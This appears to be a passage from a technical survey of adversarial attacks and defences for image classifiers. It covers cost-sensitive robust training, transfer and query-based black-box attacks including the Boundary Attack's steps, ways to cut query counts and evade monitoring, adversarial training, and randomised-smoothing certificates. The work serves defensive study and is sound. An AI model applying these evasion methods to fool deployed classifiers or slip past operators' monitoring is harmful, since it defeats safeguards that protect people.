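Two scanners face 100 files of each class, and an attacker alters every file to cause the costliest error within reach.

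- Scanner A fails on 10 files of each class. It blocks 10 harmless programs, and lets through 10 pieces of adware and 10 of ransomware. The cost is 10 × 1 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 100 = 1,110.
- Scanner B fails on 30 files of each class. It blocks 30 harmless programs and confuses 29 pieces of adware and 29 of ransomware with each other, which costs 1 apiece. It lets through one of each. The cost is 30 + 29 + 29 + 10 + 100 = 198.

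Scanner A has a higher robust accuracy than scanner B (90% against 70%), but also a higher expected harm per file (3.70 against 0.66). The ranking by expected harm depends on how much harm is assigned to each kind of error. If the scanner protects a hospital and blocking a harmless program counts as a harm of 50 instead of 1, scanner A becomes the better choice. The ranking changes when that harm reaches about 47.

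### Costs in provable training

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, built a cost matrix into a training method that proves robustness. For each image and each wrong class t, the method computes a number J, a guaranteed lower bound on how far the correct class stays ahead of t anywhere within the budget. If J is positive, no permitted change can make the model predict t. (A later section explains such proofs.) Their training loss adds two parts:

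- the ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered images;
- a weight α times the average, within each class that has costly errors, of log(1 + Σ C(y, t) · e^(−J)), summed over the costly wrong classes t.

A pair with zero cost drops out of the sum, so the model is not trained to avoid that error. With J = 2, a single error of cost 1 adds 0.13 to the loss and one of cost 10 adds 0.86.

They compared this with the same kind of training against all errors, using budgets of 0.2 for MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 2 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. "Unproven" is the share of relevant images for which the method could not rule out the errors in question.

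| Errors that count | Unproven, general training | Unproven, cost-sensitive | Error on unaltered images, general | Error on unaltered images, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39% | 3.00% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.39% | 3.29% |
| Even digit read as any other | 13.13% | 9.44% | 3.39% | 2.82% |
| Frog taken for a bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 31.80% | 27.88% |
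| Dog taken for anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% | 31.80% | 30.69% |

The gains are generally largest when few kinds of error count. Accuracy on unaltered images barely fell on MNIST, where errors rose at most from 3.39% to 3.52%, and it improved in all the CIFAR-10 tests. But general robust training is a lenient baseline, because it already lowers accuracy. In one MNIST comparison, an ordinary network misread 0.91% of unaltered digits, the generally robust one 3.49% and the cost-sensitive one 3.38%. Zhang and Evans also don't report the cost-sensitive models' robustness to all errors, so their tables don't show how much of it the narrower training lost.

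For graded costs, they imagined someone forging cheques by turning small digits into larger ones, and set the cost of each error to the square of the difference, so reading 1 as 9 has a cost of 64. Their average "robust cost" fell from 2.245 to 0.947. This measure overstates the harm from a single attack because it adds up the costs of all the wrong classes that the proof can't exclude for an image, while a forger can turn a digit into only one other digit at a time. An ordinary network trained with a similar cost matrix and no robust training made lower-cost mistakes on unaltered digits, but its robust cost did not change.

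The proofs in this method don't scale to large networks. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by basing its proofs on the model's predictions for many noisy copies of an image. When protecting CIFAR-10's cat class against one particular error, both methods could prove robustness for over 92% of cats, but overall accuracy was 80.9% with the new method and 61.2% with the older one. The paper also tested the new method on classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant, with a missed malignant lesion costing ten times as much as a false alarm. Before any attack, it recognised 41.3% of the malignant lesions, compared with 25.0% for the best method without costs. This is a clear improvement, but it still missed more than half of them. Overall accuracy was around 83% in both cases.

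### Uneven robustness between classes

Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others, and a separate line of research studies this imbalance. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes earlier work that distinguishes classes that are easier to attack from classes that attract more of the resulting errors. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found an extreme case of the second imbalance in aerial images that record many wavelengths of light. After adversarial training, images from many classes were misclassified as a single class, such as "meadows". Ordinary photographs did not show this pattern.

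*GF-Score* (2026) measures these differences between classes for a given model, without running attacks or retraining it. Most proposed remedies try to even out the differences or strengthen the weakest class. Minimising harm is a different aim, since a cost matrix may justify protecting ransomware detection far better than the other classes.

### What if the defender guesses wrong?

A defence built around one goal leaves the model open to other errors, and the defender may have misjudged what attackers want. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured this weakness. They describe the attacker by a utility matrix, which lists what she gains from each error. In one test on CIFAR-10, she gains only when the model mistakes an animal for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal.

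| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks that swap animals and vehicles | Attacks that seek any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against any error | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Against swaps only | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

If the defender guesses the attacker's goal correctly, the narrow defence gains about six points of accuracy under attack and five on unaltered images, but it loses twelve points if the attacker will accept any error. The results were worse when the defender prepared for confusions within each group, such as dog for cat. Accuracy against that goal rose by only 2.9 points, while accuracy against any error fell by 4.8. Untargeted attacks mostly cause confusions within groups, so the defender gains little by ignoring other confusions.

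On traffic signs, training against confusions within a group even seemed to improve robustness to any error, from 53.9% to 61.7% on one network. This result may be unreliable, because the untargeted attack was evidently missing errors. Another network, which was undefended, kept 15.4% accuracy when the attacker would accept any error but only 5.8% when she had to stay within the group, which is impossible if both attacks work properly.

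Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that defenders hedge by training mostly against the expected goal but using other goals in a share of the batches. In their test, each class had a single target. Hedging reduced the damage from a wrong guess, but in the worst case the model remained weaker than one trained against any error, even when every batch used a random goal. Hedging worked better when the defender was wrong about the exact target but right that attackers wanted to swap animals and vehicles. In that case, the hedged model matched the one trained against any error when about 70% of the batches used other goals. They also propose estimating attackers' goals from records of past attacks, if the defender has them.

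The other two groups answer this less fully. Zhang and Evans accept that the defender's costs and the attacker's gains will rarely match, since blocking a harmless program hurts the defender without helping a malware author. Xin and colleagues expect that in practice people know of only a few critical errors, which keeps the matrix small. Neither group addresses costs that change after training. If the bank hires a new manager, a model trained to protect the old staff list was not trained to stop burglars from impersonating her.

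## Attacks without access to the model's weights

Most attackers can't compute gradients on the model they want to fool, because its owner keeps the weights private. They can instead use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial input on her own model, called the source model, and then tries it on the victim model. In a query attack, she sends the victim model many slightly different inputs and uses its outputs to guide her search. Without the weights, her success rate depends heavily on whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. This choice barely affects the success rate of a white-box attacker, who can often push an undefended classifier into any class she likes.

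### Why errors transfer better than chosen labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They picked each target class by hand to be unrelated to the photograph. The table shows how often their adversarial images succeeded against a network that wasn't used to make them, with ranges across different pairs of networks.

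| Attack made on | Untargeted: victim gives a wrong label | Targeted: victim gives the target label |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four networks at once | 94–100% | 11–46% |

Attacking four networks at once helped the target labels transfer, although these images also differed more from the originals. Larger changes to the image did not help when the attack used only one network.

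To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. The networks' gradients were almost perpendicular, but the region labelled "anemone fish" had much the same outline in all five, so an image that leaves this region on one network has usually left it on the others too. Beyond the region, the networks disagreed about the labels. In a similar plot for a targeted attack on four networks, the fifth also had a region for the target class. Its centre was nearly the same as in the other four, but its area was much smaller.

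Suppose Ana downloads a face-recognition model, trains it on photographs of her colleagues, and alters her own photograph until the logits are 2 for Ana, 3.4 for Ben and 3.6 for Carla. The office system might give the same image logits of 2.3, 3.5 and 3.1. Neither model identifies the image as Ana, but the office system identifies it as Ben instead of Carla. To pass for Carla there, Ana would need to give Carla's logit a bigger lead on her own model, so that the image is still classified as Carla despite the differences between the two models' decision boundaries.

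Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. They judged the resulting labels by eye because Clarifai did not use ImageNet's classes. Of the images made using one network, 57% got labels unrelated to their true content, but only 2% got labels close to the target. For images made using four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Most of the attacks that missed their target would therefore have succeeded as untargeted attacks.

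### How much of the gap came from the attacks

Zhao and colleagues showed that much of the difficulty in transferring target labels from a single network lay in the attacks. The 2016 results had seemed to show that such labels hardly ever transfer. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 300 steps instead of the usual 20 or fewer, and replaced cross-entropy, whose gradient fades as the target's probability rises, with the target's logit. They also used three existing methods for improving transfer. The most helpful one randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack, so that the changes don't depend too closely on the source model.

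Both papers attacked VGG-16 with images made on ResNet-50, which allows a rough comparison:

| Attack | Steps | Target label on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy | 20 | 17.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy | 300 | 30.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, target's logit | 20 | 24.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, target's logit | 300 | 62.7% |

The images and target classes differed between the papers, so the exact size of the increase means little. But both attacked models were ordinary networks of the same design, and neither had a defence that could explain the 1%. The new loss gained less than seven points after 20 steps and more than 32 after 300, so a short test would have missed most of its advantage. Untargeted attacks converged much faster, which may be why researchers had used so few steps for both kinds of attack.

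In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in later work. When they let one targeted attack run until its results levelled off, its success rate on the victim rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The images fooled the source models almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped at that point would have missed most of the gain. But in an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained network, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the source model was still improving. An attacker who gets no feedback from the victim therefore can't tell when to stop.

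Some of the gap remained after these improvements. The attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded only 9.4% of the time when transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, a network with an unusual design. Success also depended on how highly the model had ranked the target class for the unaltered image. In one test, the logit attack succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the second-ranked class and 52.8% when it was the last of 1,000. The success rate with cross-entropy loss fell from 89.9% to 25.1%, so results from second-ranked targets alone would have wrongly suggested that cross-entropy was the stronger loss.

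Zhao and colleagues then tested 100 of their targeted images on Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels with a confidence of at least 50%. The target appeared in the list for 18% of the images, and the correct label was missing for 51%. An untargeted attack might have removed the correct label more often. Getting the target into the list is also a weaker result than making a single-label classifier return it, because the list could still contain the correct label.

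*Two Heads Are Better Than One* later improved attacks further by fine-tuning the changes in finished targeted images. For images made on DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy, this raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. For images made on ResNet-50, the success rate on Inception-v3 rose only from 3.9% to 13.6%.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Flow*, trained an image generator to produce the changes for eight target classes. With Inception-v3 as the source model, its images hit their targets 74% of the time on average, compared with 3% for the logit attack. With ResNet-152 as the source, the figures were 71% and 10%. The ResNet-152 comparison probably overstates the generator's advantage. Chen and colleagues report that the logit attack succeeded only 9.2% of the time from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reached 62.7% from the closely related ResNet-50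 at the same budget. Chen and colleagues may have run the logit attack for fewer steps or without the random resizing. The improvement with Inception-v3 is more convincing, because the logit attack does badly from that source in both papers. The generator needs a large set of training images, and the attacker has to choose the target classes before training it.

### Transfer to models that produce text

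When Zhao and colleagues put no limit on the size of the changes, the altered images began to show recognisable features of the target class. They concluded that a targeted attack transfers by adding features that many models have learned to associate with the target, while an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing features that people don't notice. If so, targeted attacks should also transfer between very different kinds of model. In 2021, targeted images that researchers made on networks with a small amount of adversarial training worked on several transformers and on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text.

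The result for CLIP matters for closed vision-language models, which accept pictures and reply in text but whose weights are private. Many vision-language models process pictures with a component similar to CLIP, so an attacker may be able to use a public model as the source. But a success rate on CLIP or on an image-labelling service does not predict the rate on a model that can reply with any sentence. To measure that rate, researchers first have to decide which replies count as hitting the target, which a later section discusses.

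*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, proposes that attacks transfer less well when the attacker specifies the output more precisely. An attacker chooses from ten labels on CIFAR-10, but from about 10²⁶ possible five-word transcripts in speech recognition. If this hypothesis is right, an image that makes a vision-language model mention a dog should transfer more easily than one that makes it produce an exact sentence about a dog.

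### Searching with queries

An attacker who can query the victim model no longer needs it to resemble her source model. If the victim returns a score for every class, she can estimate its gradient by altering the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. The simplest method changes one pixel value at a time. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so changing each one in both directions would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Newer methods change many pixels at once in random directions or, like Square Attack, don't use gradients.

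Every targeted success is also an error, so the same search never needs more queries to cause an error than to reach the target. The number of extra queries needed to reach the target depends on the attack and the model. Suya and colleagues write that score-based attacks find many untargeted examples in fewer than 100 queries. Published comparisons often cover only untargeted attacks. The main experiments in *Square Attack* (2019), for instance, are untargeted, and the targeted results are in a supplement. In the main experiments, the closest competitor needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries as Square Attack on average.

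If the victim returns only a label, small changes usually produce no visible response at all. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by working backwards. Their Boundary Attack runs like this:

1. Start from an image that already gets a label the attacker wants, even if it looks nothing like the original.
2. Take a random step that keeps the same distance from the original, and query the model.
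3. If the label still meets the goal, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label meets the goal. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original become negligible.

An untargeted attack can start from random noise, since the model is unlikely to give noise the correct label. Noise is a poor start for a targeted attack, because the model is just as unlikely to give it the label the attacker wants. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to their photographs, no network gave any photograph its target label. Ana also can't tell from a query that returns "Ben" whether she is getting closer to "Carla". She therefore starts from a photograph of Carla, which the system already labels correctly, and moves it towards her own photograph for as long as the label stays "Carla".

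The attack starts from an input that already gets the desired label, and it succeeds if it can bring the change within the budget before the queries run out. In untargeted tests on three ImageNet networks, Brendel and colleagues' attack produced smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and somewhat larger ones than DeepFool. Their method works with any goal that can be checked with a yes or no, including getting any one of a group of labels. For example, if Ana wants to pass for any colleague with access to the server room, she can start from a photograph of the one who looks most like her.

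A targeted attack needs many more queries when the attacker sees only the predicted label. For targeted attacks on ImageNet-style classifiers, Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% after 10,000 queries, while attacks that use every class's score succeed almost every time.

### Failed attacks as evidence of robustness

A low success rate for a black-box attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. The rise from 1% to 62.7% on VGG-16 came entirely from better attacks. A defender who had taken the 1% as protection against impersonation would have lost most of that protection.

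Existing query attacks are also weaker than they could be. Suya and colleagues gave targeted attackers 100,000 queries and both the label and the score of the top class. Their own attack, which used the score, succeeded a little over 30% of the time, but an attack that ignored the score did better at most query counts. Extra information can't make the best possible attack weaker, so attacks that use the score must have a lot of room for improvement.

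Even untargeted attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is when the attacker lacks the weights. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran several kinds of untargeted attack on the same CIFAR-10 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, with a budget of 8 out of 255. The table shows the accuracy of an undefended network and of one that adds random noise internally and averages its predictions.

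| Untargeted attack | Undefended | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, many small steps | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| The same attack, transferred from another model | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| Queries, first method (NES) | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Queries, second method (NATTACK) | 0.0% | 48.6% |

The transfer test alone would have made the undefended network seem more robust than the randomised one. The adversarial images came from an adversarially trained model and happened to transfer poorly. The NES attack made the randomised network look very robust, probably because the network's random outputs disrupt the attacker's gradient estimate, as Dong and colleagues argue. But a white-box attack that averaged over the randomness cut that network's accuracy to 23.5%.

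A defender should therefore use white-box tests to decide whether a model is robust, and black-box results to estimate how much effort an attack currently takes. That estimate is useful for deciding how many queries to allow, but it needs updating whenever attacks improve.

### Query limits and monitoring

Rate limits, charges per query and the risk of detection all restrict how long an attacker can search. They generally hinder targeted attacks more, because these need more queries, especially if the service also withholds its scores. But an attacker can reduce the number of queries by combining transfer and query attacks. Suya and colleagues first tried adversarial images made on four source models, then used Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer. On one benchmark, this cut the average from 2,317 queries to 117. A limit based on the number of queries a pure query attack needs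 could therefore be about 20 times too high.

A pure transfer attack needs no queries before the real attempt, so a query limit can only restrict how often the attacker tries again. Suppose each new photograph succeeded independently at the rates on Google Cloud Vision, 18% for a chosen target and 51% for any error. With five attempts, the attacker would hit the target 63% of the time and cause some error 97% of the time. A limit of one attempt would protect much better against impersonation, although about half of untargeted attacks would still succeed. In practice, attempts with similar photographs tend to fail together, so five would help the attacker less than this calculation suggests.

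An attacker with a single attempt also has to guess which image will work. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) concludes that this is hard to predict for individual images. In its experiment, no starting image had an expected targeted transfer rate above 0.6, and very few had an untargeted rate of 0.8 or more. The consequences of a failed attempt also depend on the attacker's goal. An impersonator at a locked door may get another try, but someone evading a surveillance camera fails if it recognises her once.

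Besides limiting the number of queries, an operator can monitor them for patterns. Query attacks usually send long series of nearly identical images, which the operator can detect by comparing each new image with recent ones. Label-only attacks are particularly easy to notice because they stay close to a boundary between labels. The Boundary Attack, for example, adjusts its steps so that about half of its sideways moves keep the desired label, which makes the model's answers keep switching between that label and others. In a targeted attack on face recognition, the operator can also see whom the attacker wants to impersonate and require a second form of identification for that person. In an untargeted attack, the operator can see only whose face the attacker wants to hide.

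Attackers can make the pattern harder to see by spreading their queries over several accounts or a longer period. Monitoring cannot detect a transfer attack, which may consist of one ordinary-looking image, but it can make it harder to obtain a good source model by copying the victim. Suya and colleagues cite a copying method that needs at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 model, which an operator should notice. But the attacker has to make the copy only once, and can then use it for any number of targeted or untargeted attacks.

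Limits and monitoring also depend on the operator seeing the queries. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, inside a secure enclave that hides its weights. The attacker still has only black-box access, but she can query the model as often as she likes.

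## Training and certifying a classifier for a given attack goal

Query limits and monitoring slow an attacker down, but they don't make the classifier harder to fool. A defender who controls the training can change the classifier itself, and can sometimes prove that an attacker cannot cause certain errors. Both the training and the proof depend on which errors the defender wants to prevent.

### A minimum over a maximum

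Adversarial training makes a model learn from attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as

min over θ of the average of ( max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for a change within the budget and L for the loss on the correct class y. The average runs over the data. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, which looks for the change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images this attack produces. In practice the two alternate:

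1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with a few steps of PGD, using the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, which keep their correct labels.
4. Attack the next batch with the new weights, and so on.

If the inner maximum is small enough, no attack within the budget can succeed. For cross-entropy, a maximum below log 2 (about 0.69) is enough, because the correct class then keeps more than half of the probability under every permitted change. But PGD only estimates the maximum from below, so a low training loss doesn't prove that every attack will fail. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still states the formula with the same loss on the correct label.

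### What a random target changes

Some defenders replace the inner step with a targeted attack. For each image, they draw a random wrong class t and look for the change that lowers the loss on t, then train on the result with the correct label, as before. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this departs from the min-max objective, because the inner step is no longer a search for the highest loss on y.

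The earlier classifier with two inputs and the logits A = 2, B = 1 + x1 and C = −1 + x1 + x2 shows the difference. The correct class is A, the image starts at (0, 0), and the budget is now an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, so an attacker can change the prediction to B but not to C.

| Image | Point | Probabilities of A, B, C | Loss on A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0, 0) | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.35 | A |
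| After an attack aimed at C | (0.74, 1.31) | 0.46, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.77 | A |
| After an untargeted attack | (1.48, 0.21) | 0.35, 0.56, 0.09 | 1.06 | B |

The attack aimed at C ends on an image that the model still classifies correctly. Training on that image is useful, but it doesn't train the model on the error an attacker could cause. With two wrong classes, a random draw picks B half of the time. On ImageNet, it picks any given wrong class once in 999 draws on average, so a husky's training images would mostly be perturbed towards classes such as aeroplane and teapot, and hardly ever towards malamute, the class an attacker would reach first.

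The training step still pushes B down when the attack targets another class, because the gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. The weight on B is 0.36 after the attack on C, compared with 0.56 after the untargeted attack. This may partly explain why training on random targets works at all. Gowal and colleagues tested three ImageNet models trained on random targets, which they describe as the usual practice on that dataset, and found that all three had some robustness to untargeted attacks.

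A defender could restore the original objective by targeting each wrong class in turn and training on the worst result, but the attacks would then take k − 1 times as much computation.

### Label leaking

Large-scale adversarial training turned to targeted attacks partly because of a failure in early training on untargeted ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step away from the correct label, and tested it with the same attack. They repeated the experiment with a single step towards the least likely class. The figures are accuracies.

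| Attack in both training and test | Unaltered | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct class | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The attacked images in the first row are easier to classify than the unaltered ones because of label leaking, in which the model learns to infer the correct label from the attack's change to the image. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the model classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label but misclassifies it after one that did not. An older MNIST model also leaked labels on 79 of 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leaking corrected.

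An attack on the least likely class doesn't use the correct label, so it has no label to leak. Kurakin and colleagues also compared several kinds of training under the same single-step untargeted attack, with a budget of 16:

| Training attack | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| Away from the correct class | 74.9% | 83.2% (inflated by leaking) |
| Away from the predicted class | 76.4% | 40.0% |
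| Towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.2% |

Based on this evidence, they recommended random or least-likely targets. The third row is odd because its attack is identical to the second row's on every image the model already classifies correctly, yet training on it gave almost no protection.

None of this helped much against the multi-step attack described earlier. The network trained with least-likely targets kept only 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. These figures are from 2016 and matter now mainly because they explain a habit.

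This explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true label. It compared the gradients at unaltered and attacked images and found that they could point in slightly opposite directions after training. A step that should raise the loss, judging by the gradient at the original image, then lowers it. On this account, training on single-step attacks naturally leads to leaking, with or without the label, and the model learns to bend its loss surface around the training images.

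Both accounts blame the single step, so leaking gives no reason to prefer targeted PGD to untargeted PGD.

Targeted attacks nevertheless stayed in use for ImageNet training after it moved to many-step attacks. Logit pairing used them because of concern about trivial confusions between dog breeds. They didn't save computing time, since a targeted step takes as long as an untargeted one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) estimates that training on ten-step targeted attacks takes 11 times as long as ordinary training, and training on 30-step attacks 31 times as long. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. The 30-step model kept 35.8% accuracy under long targeted attacks, but this is little evidence of its robustness to attacks that seek any error.

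### The two kinds of training compared

Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, compared the two directly on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack to measure robustness to attacks that cause any error. They tried random targets in standard adversarial training and in TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the model's output on an image and on its attacked version. In their own method, they tried both random and least-likely targets.

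| Method | Attack in training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | untargeted | 85.1% | 51.5% |
| Standard | random target | about 88% | 45.9% |
| TRADES | untargeted | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| TRADES | random target | about 86% | 52.3% |
| Their own | untargeted | 92.2% | 44.1% |
| Their own | random target | 95.0% | 40.1% |
| Their own | least likely class | 95.7% | 34.4% |

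Untargeted training always gave higher robust accuracy, while targeted training gave higher accuracy on unaltered images. Training with least-likely targets lowered robust accuracy by almost ten points, more than random targets did. This fits the argument above that the least likely class is usually a poor guide to the error an attacker would cause first. For TRADES the loss was only 0.8 points, which could be chance. If the loss is real, it may be small because TRADES trains the model to keep its whole output steady, whichever class the attack aims at.

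CIFAR-10 is an easy test of random targets because it has only ten classes, so each wrong class is drawn one time in nine on average. The loss could well be larger with 1,000 classes.

Levi and Kontorovich still chose random targets for their own method, partly because of how it defines classes. The method gives every class a twin for attacked images, so a cat can be classified as "cat" or "attacked cat", and both count as correct. An untargeted attack on a cat may only push it into the twin class, which isn't an error. A random target avoids this because it is chosen from outside both cat classes. They also wanted the attacked images of each class to be varied, and untargeted attacks may concentrate them in a few small regions.

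More recently, *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) compared fine-tuning on targeted attacks with fine-tuning on untargeted ones. It studied universal perturbations, where one fixed change has to fool the model on many different images. The targeted defence used the class the attacker would aim for, an advantage the paper describes as unrealistic. The paper's own method, which trains on inputs that make the model unusually certain, worked better than either, with attacks succeeding less than 3% of the time. Training against particular errors makes sense if the defender knows which ones matter, as with the cost matrices and group goals described earlier, but training against a random target isn't based on such knowledge.

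### One proof for each wrong class

Even successful training shows only that the model resisted the attacks someone tried. A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the prediction in a stated way, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of.

One family of methods computes, layer by layer, the range of values that a permitted change could produce in the network. Suppose such a method shows that, for every photograph within the budget around Ana's, her logit stays between 3.2 and 5.6, Ben's between 1.9 and 4.0, and Carla's between 0.4 and 2.1. Ana's lowest value is above Carla's highest, so no permitted change can make the system answer "Carla". The method can't rule out "Ben", because Ben's highest value is above Ana's lowest. "Ben" may still be unreachable, since those two extremes may never occur on the same photograph. The proofs behind Zhang and Evans's cost-sensitive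 training use tighter bounds, but they also check one wrong class at a time.

In general, a classifier resists every error within a budget if and only if, for each wrong class t, the correct class stays ahead of t everywhere in that budget. The proof against any error is therefore k − 1 proofs joined by "and". Let R_t be the largest distance within which the correct class stays ahead of t. The largest distance within which no error is possible is then

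R = the smallest R_t over all wrong classes t,

so the radius for a single target can only be equal to R or larger. In the example with A, B and C, the radius is 1 against any error and 2.12 against C, which is slightly cautious because C doesn't become the prediction until 2.24.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs of this kind are feasible only for fairly small networks, and looser methods that scale further may fail to certify images that are safe. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds this classifier from any base classifier f. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times, and returns the label that f gives most often. The base classifier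 has to be trained on noisy images first, because otherwise it would do badly on them.

Noise makes the answer stable because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap heavily. A small change to the image can therefore only slightly change the share of copies that get a particular label. To turn this into a distance, let p_c be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the label c, and let s_c = Φ⁻¹(p_c). The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, with 0.5 at 0, 0.80 at 0.84 and 0.15 at −1.04. The key fact is that if the image moves by a distance d, no s_c can change by more than d/σ. The certificate for a target t follows in three steps:

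1. After a move of d, the correct class y has a score of at least s_y − d/σ.
2. The target has a score of at most s_t + d/σ.
3. The target can't overtake while s_y − d/σ is larger than s_t + d/σ, that is, while d < (σ/2)(s_y − s_t).

So the radius for a single target is

R_t = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)).

The most probable wrong class has the smallest R_t, so putting its probability into the formula gives the radius against any error. Cohen and colleagues prove this result, and also that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities of the top two classes alone, because for any larger distance there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes.

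Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the base classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies of Ana's photograph as Ana, 15% as Ben, 4% as Dana and 1% as Carla. We treat these percentages as exact probabilities for now.

| Errors ruled out | Rival's probability | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Any, by a common shortcut | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Any | 0.15 (Ben) | 0.47 |
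| Carla or Dana | 0.04 (Dana) | 0.65 |
| Carla | 0.01 | 0.79 |

For Carla, the calculation is 0.25 × (0.84 + 2.33) = 0.79. For any error, it is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47. If an attacker changes only one value of one pixel, the guarantee against passing for Carla holds for shifts of up to about 200 out of 255, while the guarantee against any error holds only up to 120.

The shortcut uses only the top probability. It assumes that a single rival holds all of the remaining 20%, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_y) = 0.42. This reduces the certified radius only slightly for any error but greatly for Carla, because the shortcut ignores the differences between targets and gives them all the same radius.

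Even 0.79 is slightly lower than it needs to be, as 2.12 was for C. With four people on the list, the winning label must have at least a quarter of the noisy copies. Carla can have at most 23% at a distance of 0.79 and can't reach 25% before 0.83.

Xin and colleagues define the single-target and group radii in this way. They prove that the single-target radius is at least as large as the group radius, which is at least as large as the radius for any error. The gain depends on whether the target or group includes the runner-up. If it includes Ben, the radius stays at 0.47.

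### From probabilities to samples

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to find a lower confidence bound on its probability, then apply the shortcut. Their certificates are wrong at most 0.1% of the time. On 2019 hardware, each certificate took about 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

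A single-target certificate also needs an upper confidence bound on the target's probability. Xin and colleagues split the permitted 0.1% chance of error equally between the two bounds. For a group of targets, they divide the upper bound's half among the members, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously. If 80,000 of 100,000 copies are labelled Ana and 1,000 Carla, using these bounds reduces the radius from 0.79 to about 0.78. With the same proportions among 1,000 copies, it falls to about 0.66.

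Because of this splitting, the estimated single-target radius can be smaller than the shortcut's, especially when the target is the runner-up. The true single-target radius can't be smaller. Xin and colleagues therefore compute both estimates and return the larger, which is safe because a proof against any error also covers each target.

Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of goal changes the reported figure. With noise of 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, a model with standard noise training had these shares of certified images in the class to be protected:

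| Errors ruled out | Standard noise training | Training for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 22.3% | 54.8% |
| A group | 33.6% | 80.4% |
| One target | 50.4% | 92.4% |

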